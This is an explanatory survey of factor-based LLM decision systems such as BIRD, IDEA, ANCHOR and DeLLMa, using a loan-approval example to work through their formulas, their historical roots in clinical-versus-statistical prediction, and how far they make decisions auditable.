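# Factor-based decomposition of LLM decisions and whether it makes them auditable

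## What a factor-based decision is

A factor-based decision system splits a decision between a large language model (LLM) and a separate rule. The LLM reads the case and gives a value to each factor on a list, such as "stable employment", and the rule turns those values into a decision or a probability. The appeal is that someone who had no part in the decision, such as a regulator or the person it concerns, can look at the values and the rule and see how the system reached its answer, though it is harder to say how much they gain from this.

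*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system and describes a request for a €5,000 loan. The applicant has a job and moderate savings, and has been a customer for fifteen years. Below, the scenario is the general question (should the bank grant a loan?), and the case description is the information about this applicant.

The simplest way to use an LLM here is to paste in the application and ask for an answer with reasons. Suppose it replies "approve" and adds a sensible paragraph about steady income and prudent saving. The bank can't tell from that paragraph how much the job counted compared with the savings, or whether the same job would count as much for the next applicant. Asking again would only produce another paragraph of the same kind. The bank also doesn't know whether the paragraph describes what produced the verdict, since LLMs sometimes write their justifications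 after the fact.

IDEA first rates the application on four factors: stable employment, positive credit history, adequate income relative to debt, and sufficient collateral (property that the lender can take if the borrower doesn't pay). This application gets a 1 on the first three and a 0 on collateral. From those values the rule computes a probability of approval of 0.67. The applicant did get the loan in the data, so 0.67 was on the right side of 0.5, though a little low. Anyone who has the rule can put in the same four values and get 0.67 again, but there is no guarantee that people who work from a paragraph of prose will reach the same result.

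### The three parts

Every system of this type has a factor set, a step of factor determination, and a decision rule.

The factor set is the list of variables, each with a plain-language meaning and a fixed range of possible values. An LLM usually writes it. *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, had the LLM write the list from the scenario alone, before it saw any particular case. In the paper's example, a government is choosing sites for charging stations. An LLM that looks at one neighbourhood may assume that charging stations normally go where incomes are high, whereas the general question leads to more neutral factors such as accessibility. In the loan example, a list written this way would also apply the same factors to every applicant.

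In factor determination, the LLM reads the case description and judges, for each factor, whether the description implies one value, implies another, or leaves the value open. A payslip and a ten-year employment record imply that "stable employment" is 1. If a form never mentions property, collateral is undetermined rather than 0.

The decision rule is the function that takes only the factor values, not the application itself, and returns an outcome or a probability. In IDEA, He and colleagues use a formula with a weight for each factor and for pairs of factors. They fit those weights to the LLM's own answers about hypothetical applicants.

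So the decision still depends on the LLM's judgement, which went into the list of factors and their weights and goes into the reading of every new case. He and colleagues say they aim to move the LLM's knowledge into a form that people can read, not to make its inner workings transparent.

### The formula

Feng and colleagues and He and colleagues both start from the same equation, apart from notation:

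P(outcome | case) = Σ_f P(outcome | f) · P(f | case)

The left-hand side is what the bank wants, the probability of an outcome (approval) given the case description. The letter f stands for one complete set of factor values, for example "employment 1, history 1, debt 1, collateral 0". Four yes-or-no factors allow sixteen such sets, and Σ_f adds up the terms for all of them. P(outcome | f) is the decision rule, which gives the probability of approval for an applicant with exactly those values. P(f | case) is the result of factor determination, the probability that those values are the true ones given the application.

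When the application settles all four factors, one set has probability 1, the other fifteen have probability 0, and the sum shrinks to a single term. That is how the €5,000 request gets its 0.67. Now suppose the form had left collateral blank, and that the LLM put the chance of sufficient collateral at 40%. Suppose also that the rule gives 0.85 to an applicant with all four factors in place (both numbers are invented for the example). The calculation is then

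0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.742

and the missing information has entered the answer openly, as a weighted average, where an auditor can argue with the 40%.

Probability theory alone gives the term in the sum as P(outcome | f, case). Dropping "case" from that term assumes that once the factor values are fixed, nothing else in the application changes the probability of approval. This assumption is called joint sufficiency. The applicant's fifteen years as a customer give some reason to doubt it, since none of the four factors includes them.

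### Where the idea comes from

People have been splitting judgements into factors and a rule for about a century. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) traces the first test of this method to 1928, when the sociologist Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Burgess took 21 factors, such as age and number of previous offences, and counted how many were favourable in each case. Three prison psychiatrists also made forecasts. They predicted success on parole slightly better than the count did, but they were much worse at predicting failure and left many cases undecided.

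In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl made this kind of contest a research question by asking whether an expert should combine the facts about a person in his head or a formula should do it. About twenty comparisons existed at the time, and by Grove and Meehl's account the formula did at least as well in all of them. In their later tally of 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out roughly even, and 8 favoured the expert, although the experts had the advantage of extra information in most of the studies.

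In an early study covered by Grove and Meehl's review, people did much the same job that the LLM does in a factor-based system. In 1941 Wittman built a scale of 30 items to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were fairly objective, like the duration of the illness, while others were highly interpretive ratings of character. People rated the items, and fixed weights combined the ratings into a prediction. The scale was right about 90% of the 56 patients who went into remission, and the psychiatric staff were right about 52%. This suggests that a rule can be useful even when its factor values aren't hard measurements, which is encouraging for a method that gets its values by having an LLM interpret text.

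However, Recht (2025), in *The Actuary’s Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, points out that Meehl's result requires a small set of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and predictions that are judged only on average. A loan decision meets the first two conditions because it has two outcomes and factor determination turns prose into machine-readable data. The third is a problem because an applicant who wants to contest a refusal cares about their own case rather than about average accuracy.

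*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that a crude formula can beat an expert who knows more because people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. In a study by Einhorn that Dawes cites, doctors coded biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' own codings did. Dawes also found that the exact weights matter little. For graduate students at Oregon, an equally weighted sum of test score, grades and college selectivity correlated .48 with later faculty ratings, compared with .19 for the admissions committee, though the committee's figure covers only 23 of the 111 students.

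Dawes also describes bootstrapping, in which researchers fit a linear model to an expert's judgements and then use the model in place of the expert. The model usually does better because it applies the expert's policy more consistently. The one published exception he knew of was a study by Libby, in which 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers got 74% right and the models of them 72%, although Goldberg's reanalysis with rescaled inputs reversed the result. BIRD and IDEA apply much the same method to an LLM, fitting a rule to its replies about many hypothetical combinations of factor values.

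In the same article, Dawes and Corrigan replaced the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the plus and minus signs. The models did about as well on average, and equal weights beat the models of the experts in all five studies compared. Quite different weights can therefore give similar predictions, so an auditor who finds that a bank's rule is accurate has only weak evidence that it puts the right weight on collateral.

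Weights in the research above reflect what predicts an outcome, but in multi-attribute utility theory, which developed alongside it, they can express what somebody wants. The theory scores each option on several attributes and combines the scores into one number that ranks the options by preference. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, surveys the methods. Edwards (1977), in *How to Use Multiattribute Utility Measurement for Social Decisionmaking*, considered it useful in public disputes, where the parties often agree on which dimensions matter but argue over their relative importance each time a new decision comes up. Writing the weights down focuses the dispute on that disagreement.

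Dawes retells a case of this from Denver, where the police wanted a new type of bullet and civil liberties groups objected. Hammond and Adelman had the policymakers name the dimensions that mattered (stopping power, serious injury, danger to bystanders) and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the dimensions equally and found a bullet that did better on every dimension than the one in use. The city council accepted it. The bank's rule needs the same separation, because whether this applicant has enough collateral is a question of fact, while how much collateral should count is partly a question of policy that a different person may have to answer for.

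Machine learning added the last part, a trained model that does the coder's job. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) defines a concept bottleneck model as a predictor of the form f(g(x)). The function g maps a raw input x, such as a knee x-ray, to concepts that people have named, such as "bone spurs". The function f computes the final prediction, here the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can correct that one value and see how the prediction changes. In the paper's tests, accuracy fell slightly or not at all. With ten clinical concepts, the best bottleneck models graded x-rays with slightly less error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). In identifying bird species from 112 attributes, the best one did somewhat worse, with 19.9% errors against 17.5%.

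*CHOQOLATE* (2026) notes that Koh and colleagues named an approach that already existed. Early versions needed people to label the concepts in every training example, but newer ones don't. An LLM that reads loan applications doesn't need these labels either, because it already has some grasp of what "stable employment" means. Without labels, however, there are no recorded correct values to check the LLM's readings against unless someone creates them.

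### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Most of this history concerns accuracy, which is only one of the things people mean when they call a decision system trustworthy. In the loan case, accuracy means that the bank lends to people who repay. A veteran loan officer who can't explain a single decision is still accurate if nearly all of their borrowers repay.

Interpretability means that a person can understand the form the decision takes. He et al. report that, in credit decisions, stable employment raises the probability of approval by about 28 percentage points on average, and sufficient collateral by about 14. A bank manager can quickly understand these figures and judge whether the lending seems sensible.

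A rationale is faithful when its stated reasons match what produced the decision. If a rationale cites the applicant's savings, but the LLM would have approved the same request with no savings, the rationale is unfaithful, even if it reads well. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, propose testing whether an interpretable component lies on the path of the computation, so that changing it directly changes the output. The bank's four factor values pass this test, but only for the step from values to verdict, where the rule uses nothing else. They don't explain why the LLM wrote a 0 for collateral, which depends on the LLM's internal computation.

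Auditability is the degree to which an outside person can trace, recompute, contest and correct a decision. Suppose a loan applicant shows the bank the deeds to a garage. The bank changes the collateral factor from 0 to 1 and runs the decision rule again, and both sides can see how much the garage changes the result.

None of these guarantees the others. A rule that approves everyone born in March is easy to understand and recheck, and faithful to its stated reason, but no bank should use it. Conversely, the manager may find the weights reasonable even though the LLM chooses the values for reasons that have little to do with the factor names.

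A list of four factors tells the person auditing the €5,000 loan little unless it covers what matters to the decision, "Sufficient collateral: 0" is really a statement about collateral, and the rule the auditor has is the one that produced the decision. The question is exactly what must be true of the factors, their values and the rule for an auditor to gain anything over reading the paragraph, and how close existing systems come to meeting those conditions.

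## How BIRD and IDEA compute a decision from factors

BIRD and IDEA both fit their decision rules to an LLM's answers about invented cases, not to records of real decisions. They use different formulas, and they handle factors that the case description doesn't specify differently. These differences can greatly change the probability they compute for the same loan applicant.

### From example sentences to factors

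BIRD answers questions with two possible outcomes. One example is whether a cup is easier to carry for one person or for six.

Feng and colleagues first have the LLM write ten sentences for each outcome, because they found that asking it to list the relevant factors directly leaves gaps. Each sentence describes circumstances that would make that outcome more likely, even if the outcome sounds wrong. In another of their examples, someone wants to walk around while their phone charges, and the LLM has to think of reasons why a one-foot cord would give them more freedom than a six-foot one. One possible reason is that the phone is charging from a power bank in the person's pocket.

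The LLM then summarises the sentences into factors, each with a short list of possible values. In the phone example, the factors are whether the charger is portable, how far the person moves, and whether they carry the charger or leave it somewhere. For each outcome, every factor needs at least one value that favours it.

The LLM then judges which outcome each value supports, and BIRD takes the majority of three answers. BIRD discards any factor whose values make no difference, such as vehicle colour in a decision about where to build charging stations.

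Writing sentences first helps BIRD find relevant factor values. On TODAY, a set of 1,000 questions about the order of events, BIRD with Meta's Llama-3.1 found none in 46.3% of cases when the LLM listed factors directly, and in 34.0% when it wrote sentences first. BIRD returns "unknown" in these cases instead of a probability, so even the better method left about a third of the questions unanswered.

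### Rating combinations in words

For the cup question, Llama-3.1 wrote seven factors with 20 possible values in total. The factor for the cup's size and weight has four values, for example, and the one for its material has three. Choosing one value for each factor gives 1,296 combinations, and a complete decision rule needs a probability for each.

BIRD picks 128 combinations at random and asks the LLM how likely the outcome is in each. This step is called probing. The LLM sees a value for every factor, which makes the question easier than a real case with gaps in it. It answers with a verbal probability from a seven-step scale, because LLMs tend to be inaccurate and overconfident when they give percentages. IDEA uses the same seven phrases but attaches different numbers to them:

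| Phrase | BIRD (fixed) | IDEA (starting value) |
|---|---|---|
| very unlikely | 0% | 5% |
| unlikely | 20% | 15% |
| somewhat unlikely | 40% | 30% |
| neutral | 50% | 50% |
| somewhat likely | 60% | 70% |
| likely | 80% | 85% |
| very likely | 100% | 95% |

Feng and colleagues chose BIRD's numbers after consulting two psychologists, and they report that slight changes make no noticeable difference. Assigning 100% to "very likely" is still odd, since the phrase normally leaves some room for doubt. IDEA takes its starting values from psychological research on how people understand such phrases, and adjusts them later. The paper is inconsistent about those starting values, though, because another passage gives 75% for "likely" and 15% for "very unlikely".

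Whatever numbers are assigned to the phrases, they only make sense if the LLM uses the phrases in a consistent order. He et al. checked this on 7,680 pairs of combinations in which one was better on at least one factor and worse on none. The LLM rated the better combination at least as high in 87.6% of the pairs and lower in the other 12.4%. The test is lenient because it counts ties as correct.

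To see how much such mistakes matter, He and colleagues also replaced some of the LLM's ratings with a neighbouring phrase, for example "somewhat likely" instead of "likely". With a fifth of the ratings altered, accuracy on a set of German loan applications fell from 60.3% to 57.2%. The method therefore tolerates some rating errors, at least when they are small and random. The test doesn't cover an LLM that consistently overrates one kind of applicant.

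### Combining the factors

BIRD has to get from 128 ratings to 1,296 probabilities. It gives each factor value a probability of its own, P(outcome | factor value), and combines these with a formula that Bordley derived in 1982 for pooling probability judgements. In the simplified form that Feng and colleagues use, it is

P(O | f₁, …, f_N) = Π P(O | f_j) / [Π P(O | f_j) + Π (1 − P(O | f_j))]

where O is the outcome, f_j is the value of factor j, and Π means that you multiply over all N factors.

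Take an applicant with stable employment, a good credit history and no collateral, and suppose that these values have single-factor probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 (invented for the example). Then

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.224

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036

0.224 / (0.224 + 0.036) ≈ 0.86

The formula is easier to follow in odds, which are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. The three values have odds of 4, 2.33 and 0.67. Multiplying them gives combined odds of 6.2, which is again a probability of 0.86.

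The result is higher than any of the three inputs, which average only 0.63. Feng and colleagues want the formula to behave this way because someone with several pieces of evidence should be more certain than someone with only one.

Bordley's full formula also has a weight for each factor and a starting probability for the outcome. BIRD sets every weight to 1 and the starting probability to 50% because Feng and colleagues had no prior information that suggested other values. A bank may well have such information. If it approves only 10% of applicants, an uninformative factor value leaves the probability of approval at 0.1. The simplified formula combines two such values into a probability of 0.012, even though neither is evidence against the applicant.

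In BIRD, the LLM's ratings of whole combinations can partly make up for this, because BIRD fits the single-factor probabilities to those ratings. Each probability starts at 75% if the value supports the outcome, 50% if it is neutral and 25% if it supports the opposite. BIRD then adjusts the probabilities in small steps to bring the formula's results closer to the LLM's ratings. For the cup question, it adjusts 20 numbers instead of 1,296.

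BIRD minimises an error with two parts. The first is the squared difference between the formula's probability and the number assigned to the LLM's phrase. The second, a ranking loss, penalises any factor value that ends up favouring the wrong outcome. BIRD averages the probabilities of all combinations containing a value and checks whether the average is on the same side of 50% as the LLM's original judgement. Without this penalty, stable employment could end up counting against an applicant just because that matched the 128 ratings slightly better. Dropping either part lowered BIRD's accuracy on TODAY by about nine percentage points.

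The benefit of fitting the numbers depends on the LLM. Compared with leaving them at 75%, 50% and 25%, fitting raised accuracy on the three test sets by at most 1.5 points with Llama-2 and by 5.6 to 8.8 points with Llama-3.1. The Llama-2 result resembles Dawes's finding that a model can do well if it only gets the direction of each factor right, but the Llama-3.1 result suggests that the exact numbers can matter too.

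### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that one factor is "stable employment" and another is "regular salary". Nearly everyone who has one has the other, so the second factor merely restates the first. If each has a probability of 0.8, the formula gives

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 0.94

The second factor gives the bank no new information, but it raises the probability of approval from 0.8 to 0.94. A third such factor would raise it to 0.98.

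Multiplying the odds like this is correct only if the factors are independent given the outcome. Among approved applicants, those with stable employment would have to be just as likely to receive a regular salary as those without it, and the same would have to hold among refused applicants. This is plainly false for employment and salary, and at least doubtful for many other factors an LLM might list for the same decision.

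Bordley's weights could correct the problem. With a weight of one half on each of the two overlapping factors, the formula gives the correct value of 0.8. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights partly express how correlated the factors are. However, setting every weight to 1 makes no correction.

Fitting the formula to whole combinations only partly corrects for overlapping factors. Suppose the LLM rates an applicant with both stable employment and a regular salary as "likely" to get the loan, which sets the target at 0.8. BIRD can reach it by lowering each factor's probability from 0.8 to 0.67. But if an application mentions the job and not the salary, BIRD treats a regular and an irregular salary as equally likely. If the irregular salary has a probability of 0.33, the result is 0.65. The applicant loses credit for the job because the application left out a fact that the bank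 could have guessed. Overlapping factors can therefore make the result too high or too low, depending on which of them the case description mentions.

Bordley's formula also requires non-interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor doesn't depend on the values of the others. This assumption often fails in lending. Collateral may matter a great deal for an applicant without a secure salary and hardly at all for an applicant with one, but BIRD multiplies the odds by the same number for both.

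Feng and colleagues justify the formula partly by assuming that factors are conditionally independent, meaning that once the case is given, knowing one factor's value doesn't help predict another's. But independent factors can still interact in their effect on the decision. For example, whether a dinner guest has a nut allergy is independent of whether the dessert contains nuts, but the danger arises only when both are true. A formula that gives each factor a fixed effect can't express that.

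### Reading the case description

The work so far depends only on the scenario, so BIRD can do it once and reuse the result for every case. When the LLM reads a new case, it may select a value only if the text would imply that value in most situations. BIRD takes the majority of three answers and then has the LLM check its choices.

In Feng and colleagues' example, a proposed site for a charging station is on a busy highway with no existing stations. The LLM keeps the factors "no nearby charging stations" and "on a major travel route". It removes "nearby amenities like restaurants" because the description doesn't mention any, although many busy highways have them.

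BIRD assigns a probability of 1 to any value the description implies. If the description doesn't determine a factor's value, BIRD gives every possible value the same probability. Suppose the loan application above had not mentioned collateral, and sufficient collateral has a single-factor probability of 0.6. The formula gives 0.86 without sufficient collateral and 0.93 with it, so BIRD returns the average, 0.90.

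Treating a factor's values as equally likely is meant to be neutral, but the result depends on how the LLM divided the factor. With the two values "sufficient" and "insufficient", the method gives an applicant who doesn't mention collateral a 50% chance of having enough. If the LLM had written "sufficient", "partial" and "none", the chance would be 33%. The bank's own records might show that neither figure is close to the true rate.

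Conditional independence matters when the description leaves more than one factor unspecified, because BIRD then multiplies the probabilities of the separate values. If an application omits both employment and income, BIRD assigns 25% to each of the four combinations, including the fairly unusual case of an applicant with an adequate income but no stable work.

### IDEA's factors and its rule

He and colleagues allow each factor only two values, 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable. The LLM writes 20 descriptions of situations that would lead to an outcome and condenses them into factors. It then checks that the two values of each factor support different outcomes (discriminability) and that the factors together capture everything in the case description that bears on the decision (coverage). In one of the paper's examples, the LLM finds that its factors include budget limits but miss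 the growth in demand for cloud services, so it proposes a factor for demand. The checks repeat until the list of factors stops changing.

Unlike BIRD, IDEA therefore lets the LLM see a case while it chooses the factors. This should catch more of the relevant factors, but it also lets the details of one case influence which factors the LLM chooses. A new factor needs new probing because the old rule has no weight for it. The check can also miss relevant details, such as the applicant's fifteen years as a customer in the €5,000 loan case.

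With up to eight factors there are at most 256 combinations, and IDEA has the LLM rate all of them. For longer lists it picks 256 at random. The rule it fits to these ratings is a logistic regression with pairwise interactions:

P(approve | f) = σ(α + Σ β_j f_j + Σ γ_ij f_i f_j)

The expression in brackets is the logarithm of the odds, which the function σ converts to a probability. The number α is the value of that expression for an applicant with a 0 on every factor, β_j is the effect of factor j, and γ_ij is an extra effect that applies only when factors i and j are both 1.

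Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, so if BIRD had only two-valued factors, its rule would be a logistic regression like IDEA's but without the γ terms. Those terms allow IDEA to drop the assumption of non-interaction, at least for pairs of factors.

He et al. report some of the coefficients from their credit rule. Stable employment has a β of 1.82 and an acceptable debt ratio has a β of 1.67, with an interaction of 0.62 between them. For an applicant with a 0 on every other factor, stable employment multiplies the odds of approval by about 6. If the applicant also has an acceptable debt ratio, stable employment multiplies the odds by about 11.5. The rule gives stable employment more weight when the debt ratio is acceptable, a plausible interaction that BIRD could not represent.

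A negative interaction can also correct for double counting. If "stable employment" and "regular salary" each add 1.4 to the log-odds, an interaction of −1.4 cancels the second contribution when both are present. This works only if the LLM's ratings reflect the overlap. If the LLM gives a higher rating when the same fact appears in two wordings, the resulting rule will also double count it.

Interactions make a rule harder to read, since four factors have six pairs and eight have 28. IDEA therefore adds a penalty that sets small interactions to exactly zero but does not apply to the β terms. In a test with commonsense questions, the chosen penalty removed 45.8% of the interactions. A penalty ten times as strong removed 87.5%, and accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 93.6%, which may be acceptable to someone who wants a shorter rule. For the largest LLM tested, though, removing every interaction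 lowered average accuracy across five datasets from 78.6% to 71.0%.

### Learning what "likely" means

IDEA needs numbers to fit this rule, but the LLM has given only phrases such as "likely". BIRD assigns each phrase a number in advance. IDEA argues that nobody knows which number a given LLM's "likely" stands for, so it estimates the numbers along with the weights. This is circular, because estimating either one requires the other.

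IDEA uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method, to estimate both its decision rule and the probability that each verbal rating stands for. EM starts with a guess at both and then alternates between two steps. In the first step, IDEA estimates the probability behind the LLM's rating of each combination of factors. Suppose that the current rule gives an applicant 0.60, and that the LLM rated the same applicant "likely", which currently stands for 0.85. IDEA gives the two numbers equal weight, so its estimate is the midpoint, 0.725. (The paper's appendix averages the log-odds instead, which gives 0.74.)

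In the other step, IDEA refits the weights to these estimates and updates the number for each phrase. The new number for "likely" is the average of the estimates for all the combinations that the LLM called likely. Limits on each number keep the phrases in order, so "likely" can't end up below "unlikely". IDEA repeats the two steps until almost nothing changes, typically after 15 to 30 rounds.

Those limits are important because averaging alone would allow every phrase to stand for the same number and every applicant to receive that number, in which case the rule and the phrases would agree perfectly. The choice of starting values, the limits, and a penalty for ending up on the wrong side of 50% prevent this.

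The procedure doesn't use actual loan outcomes, which would be a better basis for the probabilities. He et al. call them calibrated, which would normally mean that about 67 of every 100 applicants with a score of 0.67 turn out to be good borrowers. Their test checks whether the system ranks pairs of cases by strength of evidence the same way human judges do. The system could pass this test even if its probabilities were all too close to 50%, so it's safer to read 0.67 as a measure of how strongly the LLM's ratings lean towards approval.

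Learning the numerical values for the phrases seems to improve decisions. With fixed values, the largest LLM's average accuracy fell from 78.6% to 71.8%.

### Filling in what the case leaves out

When the case description doesn't specify some factors, IDEA prompts the LLM to fill in all the missing values at once to fit the rest of the case, instead of assigning equal probabilities to the possible values. It does this 50 times, at a setting that makes the answers vary. The rule then gives a probability for each completed case, and IDEA reports the average.

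An example shows why it matters that the LLM fills in the values together. Suppose that the rule gives 0.9 to an applicant with both stable employment and adequate income, and 0.2 to anyone who lacks either. The application mentions neither. BIRD's method gives each of the four combinations 25%, so the result is

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.375

Now suppose that the LLM fills in both as present in 45% of its completions, both as absent in another 45%, and one of each in the remaining 10%. The result becomes

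0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.515

In both calculations, the applicant has a 50% chance of stable employment and a 50% chance of adequate income. The calculations differ only in how the two factors are connected, but if the bank approves everyone above 0.5, that difference determines whether the applicant gets the loan.

The disadvantage is that the answer varies between runs. In this example, the standard error with 50 completions is about 0.05, so a second run on the same application could easily give 0.47 and a refusal. He et al. average three runs in their experiments, which reduces the variation but doesn't remove it. BIRD's sum doesn't vary once the factor values are settled. Reproducing an IDEA decision exactly requires the saved completions as well as the rule.

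The 45% is also only the share of completions in which the LLM imagined a well-paid applicant with a steady job, and the bank's real applicants may be quite different. Still, a rough idea of how income and employment go together is probably better than assuming they're unrelated.

### More factors, with more overlap

*ANCHOR* (Qiu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid BIRD's "unknown" answers by using a much longer list of factors. More factors overlap in a longer list, which makes double counting worse, so ANCHOR changes both how the LLM builds the list and how the system combines the evidence.

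BIRD chooses each factor together with its possible values, while ANCHOR works bottom-up. In ANCHOR, the LLM writes a batch of sentences for and against the outcomes, extracts every separate consideration from them, and continues until it has a target number of factors, 80 for the commonsense questions. For one of those questions, whether noodles cook more efficiently in hot or warm water, the list includes both "reduced sticking" and "clumping reduction", which are nearly the same thing.

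A clustering algorithm then groups factors with similar meanings. The LLM gives each group a theme, such as "Clumping Prevention", and removes redundant factors. The resulting two-level hierarchy makes the long list quick to search. For a new case, ANCHOR finds the three groups closest in meaning to the case description and the five closest factors in each. The LLM then votes three times on which of these factors (at most 15) the description supports, and reviews the selected factors once more.

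A factor in ANCHOR is either present or ignored, with no equivalent of the 0 that IDEA assigns for missing collateral. If an applicant reports owning nothing, this affects the result only if the list contains a separate factor for it, such as "insufficient collateral".

ANCHOR also drops probing. It asks the LLM directly for the probability of the outcome given each single factor and puts the answers into a naive Bayes model, in which the factors are independent given the outcome. With a starting probability of 50%, the model's equation is the same as BIRD's simplified formula. BIRD, however, adjusts its single-factor probabilities to fit ratings of whole combinations. ANCHOR's naive Bayes model has no such adjustment, so two factors at 0.8 give 0.94.

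To counter this, Qiu and colleagues add a causal Bayesian network, which puts an extra layer between the factors and the outcome. The LLM sorts the relevant factors into groups and proposes a hidden yes-or-no variable behind each group. For example, "stable employment" and "regular salary" might both be signs of a hidden variable "financially secure". The two factors then count as evidence about financial security, and affect the conclusion about the loan only through that variable.

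Suppose that 80% of approved applicants are financially secure and 20% of refused ones are. Suppose also that each of the two signs appears in 80% of secure applicants and 20% of insecure ones. The probability of seeing both signs is

approved: 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.52

refused: 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16

and the probability of approval is 0.52 / (0.52 + 0.16) ≈ 0.76, compared with 0.94 in naive Bayes. A third sign raises it only to 0.79. However many signs of financial security the application contains, the result can never go above 0.8, because that is all that certainty about financial security would be worth.

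Calling the method "causal" is an overstatement, because the LLM proposes the hidden variables and the grouping, and ANCHOR doesn't test them against data about causes. If the LLM puts "stable employment" and "regular salary" in different groups, the double counting returns.

ANCHOR's final answer is a weighted average of the two models, so some of the overcounting remains by design. With the larger of two Qwen2.5 LLMs, the two models are weighted equally, which gives 0.85 in the example. With the smaller LLM, naive Bayes counts for 80%, which gives 0.91.

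In its main test, ANCHOR estimates probabilities separately for two case descriptions that favour the same outcome. These are then checked against human judgements of which description supports the outcome more strongly, or whether the two are equal. With the larger Qwen model, ANCHOR had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.606. BIRD scored 0.421, or 0.526 when Qiu and colleagues forced it to match every case to at least one factor. ANCHOR found relevant factors for 99.95% of cases, while BIRD in its original form found them for 87.8%. BIRD was slightly better at recognising pairs of equal strength, scoring 0.306 to ANCHOR's 0.278.

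Qiu and colleagues also added ANCHOR's parts to BIRD one at a time. The longer factor list raised BIRD's score from 0.513 to 0.532. Adding ANCHOR's search method lowered the score slightly, to 0.526, but greatly reduced the computation needed to match cases to factors. Adding the combination of naive Bayes and the causal network raised it to 0.568. Most of the improvement came from changing how the system combined the evidence rather than from the longer factor list.

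The causal network helped the larger LLM more than the smaller one. Removing it lowered ANCHOR's score from 0.596 to 0.506 with the larger LLM, but only from 0.572 to 0.558 with the smaller one. With the larger LLM, the lowest score, 0.400, came from a version that had the long list of factors but no clustering. That is consistent with the worry about overlapping factors, but this version also lacked the two-level search, so the comparison can't separate the two causes.

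These figures come from a single commonsense benchmark, and three of the paper's authors expanded its test set by hand from 350 to 530 pairs. The figures are reasonable evidence that handling overlap matters, but weaker evidence of how well the method would work on loan applications.

Qiu and colleagues also warn that fewer "unknown" answers may mean more confident answers based on the wrong factors. A loan officer who sees "unknown" will probably read the application. If the system has matched the application to a factor that doesn't apply and returns 0.85, the officer has no obvious reason to read it.

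## What weighs the factors: a formula, a trained layer or the language model

BIRD, IDEA and ANCHOR all use a formula to weigh the factors in the last step, but other factor-based systems use a neural network layer or the LLM itself. This choice determines how much of the decision an outsider can recompute.

*Decision-Centric Design for LLM Systems* (2026) argues for a separate, deterministic decision function. Given the same inputs, this function always selects the same action, even if some of the inputs are noisy estimates from an LLM. When a decision turns out badly, people can then find out which part caused it. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, the LLM may have misread the payslip or the rule may have put too much weight on collateral, and each error needs a different fix.

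### Choosing the action with a formula

*DeLLMa* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a formula to choose between actions, whereas BIRD and IDEA use one to estimate a probability. In its main example, a Californian farmer is deciding which of up to seven fruits to plant. The LLM receives a government report on the fruit market, along with current prices and yields.

The factors in DeLLMa are things nobody knows yet, such as next year's demand for avocados. The LLM lists these factors, gives each a few possible values, and rates how likely each value is with a phrase such as "somewhat likely". Code converts the phrases into numbers and scales them so that the probabilities for each factor add to 1. The code then treats the factors as independent and draws random combinations with one value for each factor. Liu and colleagues call each combination a state.

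The formula also needs utilities, which are numbers for how good each action would be in each state. The LLM doesn't give these numbers directly. It gets batches of 32 pairs, each made up of an action and a state, and ranks them by how well they serve the farmer's goal. Code splits the rankings into comparisons between two pairs and fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning wins and losses into scores. In this model,

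P(A ranks above B) = exp(β_A) / [exp(β_A) + exp(β_B)]

where β_A and β_B are the scores of A and B. DeLLMa uses the scores as utilities and calculates

expected utility of an action = Σ P(state | case) · U(state, action)

Liu and colleagues' method averages the utility of each action over the sampled states and picks the action with the highest average. Code does this calculation, not the LLM.

For the loan, the actions are approving and refusing. Suppose that the only unknown is whether the applicant will keep their job, and that the LLM's ratings put this at 0.8. Suppose also that the utility is 1 for a loan to someone who keeps their job, −3 for a loan to someone who loses it, and 0 for a refusal (all invented). The expected utility of approving is

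0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2

This is more than 0, so the bank approves the loan. At a probability of 0.7 the result would be −0.2 and the bank would refuse. The decision changes at 0.75, so the applicant can see how sure the bank needs to be about the job. IDEA's 0.67 doesn't show this, because a probability of approval doesn't show how much worse a bad loan is than a missed good one.

The utilities are harder to defend than the arithmetic. A ranking gives the order of the outcomes but not the distance between them. The LLM may rank the unpaid loan last every time, whether the bank stands to lose €500 or €5,000. The Bradley–Terry model infers the distances from how consistently one outcome ranks above another, which doesn't measure how much money is at stake. If the unpaid loan's utility were −6 instead of −3, the bank would have to be 86% sure about the job instead of 75%.

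In the paper's algorithm, the LLM also receives the farmer's whole prompt, including the market report, when it ranks the pairs. Details from the report can therefore affect the utilities without appearing in any factor. In the loan example, the applicant's fifteen years as a customer could raise the utility of approval in every state, and an auditor who recomputed the sum would find nothing wrong.

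Liu and colleagues call DeLLMa human-auditable because a user can look at the forecasts and utilities behind a choice. They illustrate this with a small decision tree, but a full tree for seven fruits, with 64 sampled states for each, contains 448 utilities.

They also compared GPT-4's preferences with their own on a set of pairs. GPT-4 agreed with them in 70.4% of cases, and they agreed with each other in 77.5%. This suggests the rankings are reasonable, but it doesn't test whether a user could find a mistake in them.

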